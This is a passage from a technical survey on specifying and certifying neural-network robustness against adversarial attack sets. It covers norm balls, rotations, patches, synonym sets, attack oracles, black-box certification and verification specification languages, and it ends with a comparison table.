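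Dai and colleagues describe an attack space by its type and strength, such as an ℓ2 change and a radius of 0.5. Strength is most useful when the sets are nested, so that each stronger attack includes all the weaker ones. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) explain in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that a low worst-case error on the larger set guarantees a low one on the smaller set, but not the other way round.

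Rotations of up to ten degrees include all rotations of up to five degrees, so the sets are nested and a certificate for the larger one also covers the smaller. A certificate for rotations of exactly ten degrees would not cover a rotation of five degrees. A synonym list does not define an attack strength until someone limits the number of replacements.

To describe a union of two attack spaces, it is enough to say that x′ may come from either. For a composition, the second attack must also be defined on inputs that the first has altered. A contrast adjustment meets this requirement because its formula applies to any image. A synonym list restricted to words that fit the original sentence does not, because it doesn't specify which substitutions are allowed after another attack has rewritten that sentence.

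Dai and colleagues' composition formula can underestimate the attacker. It applies the most damaging change of one kind, then the most damaging change of the next kind, and takes the worst sequence. Suppose the input is the number 0 and the loss equals the final value. One attack adds −3, 0 or 1, and the other either squares the number or leaves it alone. The formula always chooses to add 1, because that raises the loss most at that step, and it never gets above 2. An attacker who subtracts 3 and then squares the result reaches 9. A certificate for a composition therefore has to allow for every intermediate input, including those with low loss.

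### Labels and coverage

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) note in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* that the usual definition of robust error can count even a perfect labelling rule as wrong if true labels change inside T(x). One could instead count only the altered inputs that the classifier mislabels, but this requires their true labels, which ordinary test data do not include.

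The expectation that the label stays constant must therefore be justified by knowledge of the task. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a ten-degree rotation, but a handwritten 6 becomes a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees. A small edit distance doesn't guarantee a constant label either, since deleting "not" from a film review, as in the earlier example, can reverse its meaning.

Whether a set covers real attacks is also an empirical question. Dai and colleagues list several applications where designers cannot anticipate every attack, including surveillance, where clothing can defeat the cameras, face authentication, where the lighting can change, and watermarking, where edits can remove the mark. A defender can still measure coverage on examples, as Wong and Kolter did for learned sets. For a synonym set, the defender could ask people to reword a hundred sentences and count how many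 rewordings the set contains.

### The computer's arithmetic

In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) describe a gap between the specified network and the program that runs. Many programs rescale the pixels before passing them to the network, but the specification often omits this step. Suppose the program divides every brightness value by 0.25. A change of 8/255 in the picture then becomes 32/255 at the network's input. If the specification allows only 8/255 at that point, the certificate covers changes of just 2/255 in the picture.

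Rounding can also make the set the computer checks differ from the one specified. The definition of a synonym set avoids this problem because a word is either on the list or not.

Robust error can be undefined when inputs are real numbers. Ashtiani and colleagues construct a rule T for which the set of vulnerable inputs has no well-defined probability, although the classifier is a simple threshold. This cannot happen on a computer, which can represent only finitely many inputs.

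### Learning from an attack oracle

Even if nobody can describe T(x), a defender may have a program that searches it for attacks. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro study what a learner can achieve with a perfect attack oracle. It takes a classifier and a labelled input, and either returns a member of T(x) that the classifier misclassifies or reports that none exists.

Their simplest algorithm calls the oracle on each training input in turn. Whenever the oracle returns an altered input, the algorithm adds it to the training data with the original label and updates the classifier. It stops after a full pass in which the oracle returns no altered inputs.

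The number of updates depends on the Littlestone dimension of the family of classifiers. This is the largest number of mistakes that a sequence of examples can force on the best possible learner, if the learner is told the right answer after each guess and some classifier in the family is always right. Suppose a classifier outputs "day" when the brightness is above a threshold, with 1,024 possible thresholds. A learner that always guesses from the middle of the remaining thresholds makes at most ten mistakes. If some threshold withstands every attack, the algorithm needs at most 11 passes over 1,000 training inputs, or 11,000 calls to the oracle.

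This guarantee holds for any attack space, and Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro prove that it can be achieved exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. The dimension is infinite if the threshold can be any real number, because a sequence of examples can keep halving the remaining interval for ever.

Without a description, a learner may also have to call the oracle to find out which of many attack spaces is the real one. Their lower bound concerns a learner who already knows everything about the data. With 1,024 thresholds, such a learner can need about five calls, whereas one with a description would need none.

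The work required can be far greater for a defender who wants to reuse an ordinary learning algorithm, one without any guarantee of robustness. With an explicit description of T(x), the number of times the defender must run that algorithm depends on the logarithm of the set's size. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020) shows that with only an attack oracle, the work can grow in proportion to the size itself. For a sentence with 95 trillion synonym versions, the base-2 logarithm of the size is about 46. Growth in proportion to size is a worst case. A defender who knows that the set is a product of word lists can do much better, but that knowledge is already a description of the set.

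A perfect attack oracle is also a certifier, because a result of "no attack exists" is a certificate. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro acknowledge that someone still has to specify T inside the oracle. The learning algorithm therefore doesn't need the description, but the defence as a whole still does. They also acknowledge that a perfect oracle is generally intractable, even for simple attack spaces. As with verifiers, a defender can handle a union of attack spaces by calling a perfect oracle for each in turn.

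When an attacker is imperfect and does not adapt over time, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro guarantee low error only against future attacks by that attacker. A better attacker could still succeed, so the guarantee is not a certificate.

They also consider a defender who faces a real attacker, learns the true label after each attack and then updates the classifier. If some classifier in the family withstands every permitted attack, the number of successful attacks never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, whatever T is. For the 1,024 thresholds, the attacker can succeed at most ten times.

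This resembles the resilience that Dai and colleagues want, and it does not require a description of T. But the bound is useful only for small families of classifiers. For a neural network with a million weights of 32 bits each, the general bound is 32 million successful attacks. The defender also cannot tell whether the last successful attack has already happened, so the bound does not certify any particular input.

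### Certifying a classifier from its answers alone

Sometimes the attack set has a complete description, but the customer can only submit inputs to the classifier and read its labels, and cannot inspect the network. Ashtiani and colleagues ask when such a customer can estimate how often the classifier fails somewhere in T(x).

For linear classifiers on two-pixel pictures, the customer can check an ℓ1 ball by submitting only the picture and the four corners of the diamond around it. If all five get the same label, so does the whole diamond, because a straight boundary cannot cut off part of a diamond without cutting off a corner. Testing 738 randomly chosen pictures this way takes 3,690 queries and estimates the robust error to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

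The ℓ2 ball is a disc, so it has no corners. The customer can test any number of points on its edge, and a straight boundary can still pass between two of them and cut off a thin sliver. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that no deterministic procedure with a fixed limit on queries can certify linear classifiers on this set. They leave open whether a randomised one could.

The customer can succeed by accepting a slightly pessimistic answer. Suppose the disc has radius 1, and the customer is willing to reject a classifier that fails only between radius 1 and 1.01. Then 23 evenly spaced points at distance 1.01 are enough, because the polygon they form encloses the disc. Reducing the margin from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes about ten times as many points.

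Ashtiani and colleagues call a set of points a witness set if the labels on it always determine whether the decision changes anywhere in T(x). Some families of classifiers have no finite witness set, even with a margin. For example, if each classifier in a family labels a single point "night" and every other point "day", no finite number of queries can rule out that the "night" point lies in T(x).

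The disc has an exact formula in all these examples, so the obstacle is the customer's limited knowledge of the classifier. Even a perfect description of the attack set is not enough without some limit on how the classifier can behave. Randomized smoothing provides such a limit by certifying a vote over the classifier's outputs on noisy copies of the input, instead of certifying the original classifier.

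### Specification languages

To run a verifier, someone has to write the attack set in a form the software can read. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical definition, in which a specification consists of one condition on the input and one on the output. The definition allows any condition on the input, but the paper's worked example is an ℓ∞ ball.

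The usual language for such specifications is VNN-LIB, which the verification competition VNN-COMP uses. Alberti and colleagues describe a VNN-LIB specification as a list of linear constraints on the inputs and outputs, all of which must hold at once. For the two-pixel network from the section on certification methods, with a limit of 0.1 per pixel, the constraints would be that x₁ is between 0.5 and 0.7, x₂ is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the score is positive. An ℓ∞ ball around a CIFAR-10 picture takes 3,072 such ranges.

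Even other norm balls are hard to describe. An ℓ2 ball has a curved surface, so no finite list of linear constraints can describe it exactly. An ℓ1 ball has flat sides, but it has 2³⁰⁷² of them for a CIFAR-10 image. Extra variables for the absolute changes would shorten the list of constraints, but Alberti and colleagues report that the language allows no free variables except the inputs and outputs. A two-by-two patch would need 961 specifications, one for each position.

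A defender can describe a learned set to a verifier by joining the generator to the classifier, as Wu and colleagues did. The specification then needs only a range for each latent variable. The same approach works for rotations if the verifier supports the operations in the rotation program.

Alberti and colleagues criticise VNN-LIB because it cannot express properties of several networks, or properties that compare several runs of one network. It also leaves out transformations such as pixel rescaling. Their platform, CAISAR, offers a higher-level language with arithmetic on vectors. In one example, the input of a first network changes by at most 0.01, its output goes into a second network, and the second network's label must stay the same. A generator followed by a classifier has the same structure.

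Existing verifiers cannot accept such a specification directly, so CAISAR rewrites parts of it as additional operations in the network, then translates the result for nine verification tools, including winners of VNN-COMP. This account of VNN-LIB dates from 2025, and later versions may lift some of the limits.

A more expressive specification language helps only if its user knows what to specify. Alberti and colleagues observe that for images and text, a full statement of what a network should do is often impractical or even impossible, which is one reason the field has concentrated on small changes around a given input. A user who wants to certify a filter against all paraphrases would face the same difficulty, however expressive the language.

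### Six kinds of attack set compared

The scores in the table are judgements based on the methods and results above. "Partly" means that the set meets the requirement only approximately, with heavy computation, or under extra conditions. Any of these sets can form part of a union, so the scores for combinations depend mainly on composition.

| Requirement | Norm balls | Unions of norm balls | Rotations | Patches | Synonym sets | Learned sets |
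|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership test | Yes | Yes | Partly: search over angles | Yes | Yes | Partly: search may miss a match |
| Enclosure or linear maximum | Yes | Yes: take the largest maximum | Yes: lines or boxes | Yes: one box per position | Yes: word by word | Partly: small networks only |
| Predictable noise | Yes, but weak for ℓ∞ | Partly: each norm suits different noise | Partly: needs an interpolation bound | Partly: masks replace noise | Partly: random deletion, for few changes | No |
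| Measure of strength | Yes: radius | Partly: one radius per norm | Yes: angle | Yes: patch size | Partly: needs a limit on replacements | Partly: radius depends on the generator |
| Rules for combinations | Yes | Yes | Partly: interpolation errors add up | Partly: two patches cost far more | Partly: lists may depend on context | Partly: may fail on altered inputs |
| Constant true label | Yes, at small radii | Yes, at small radii | Yes, at small angles | Partly: a patch can hide the object | Partly: depends on the list | Partly: depends on the training data |
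| Evidence of coverage | No: rarely measured | No: rarely measured | Partly: flat pictures only | Partly: size and number must be known | No: omits ordinary rewordings | Partly: average coverage only |
| Computer's arithmetic | Partly: rounding | Partly: rounding | Partly: depends on interpolation and padding | Yes | Yes | Partly: rounding in the generator |
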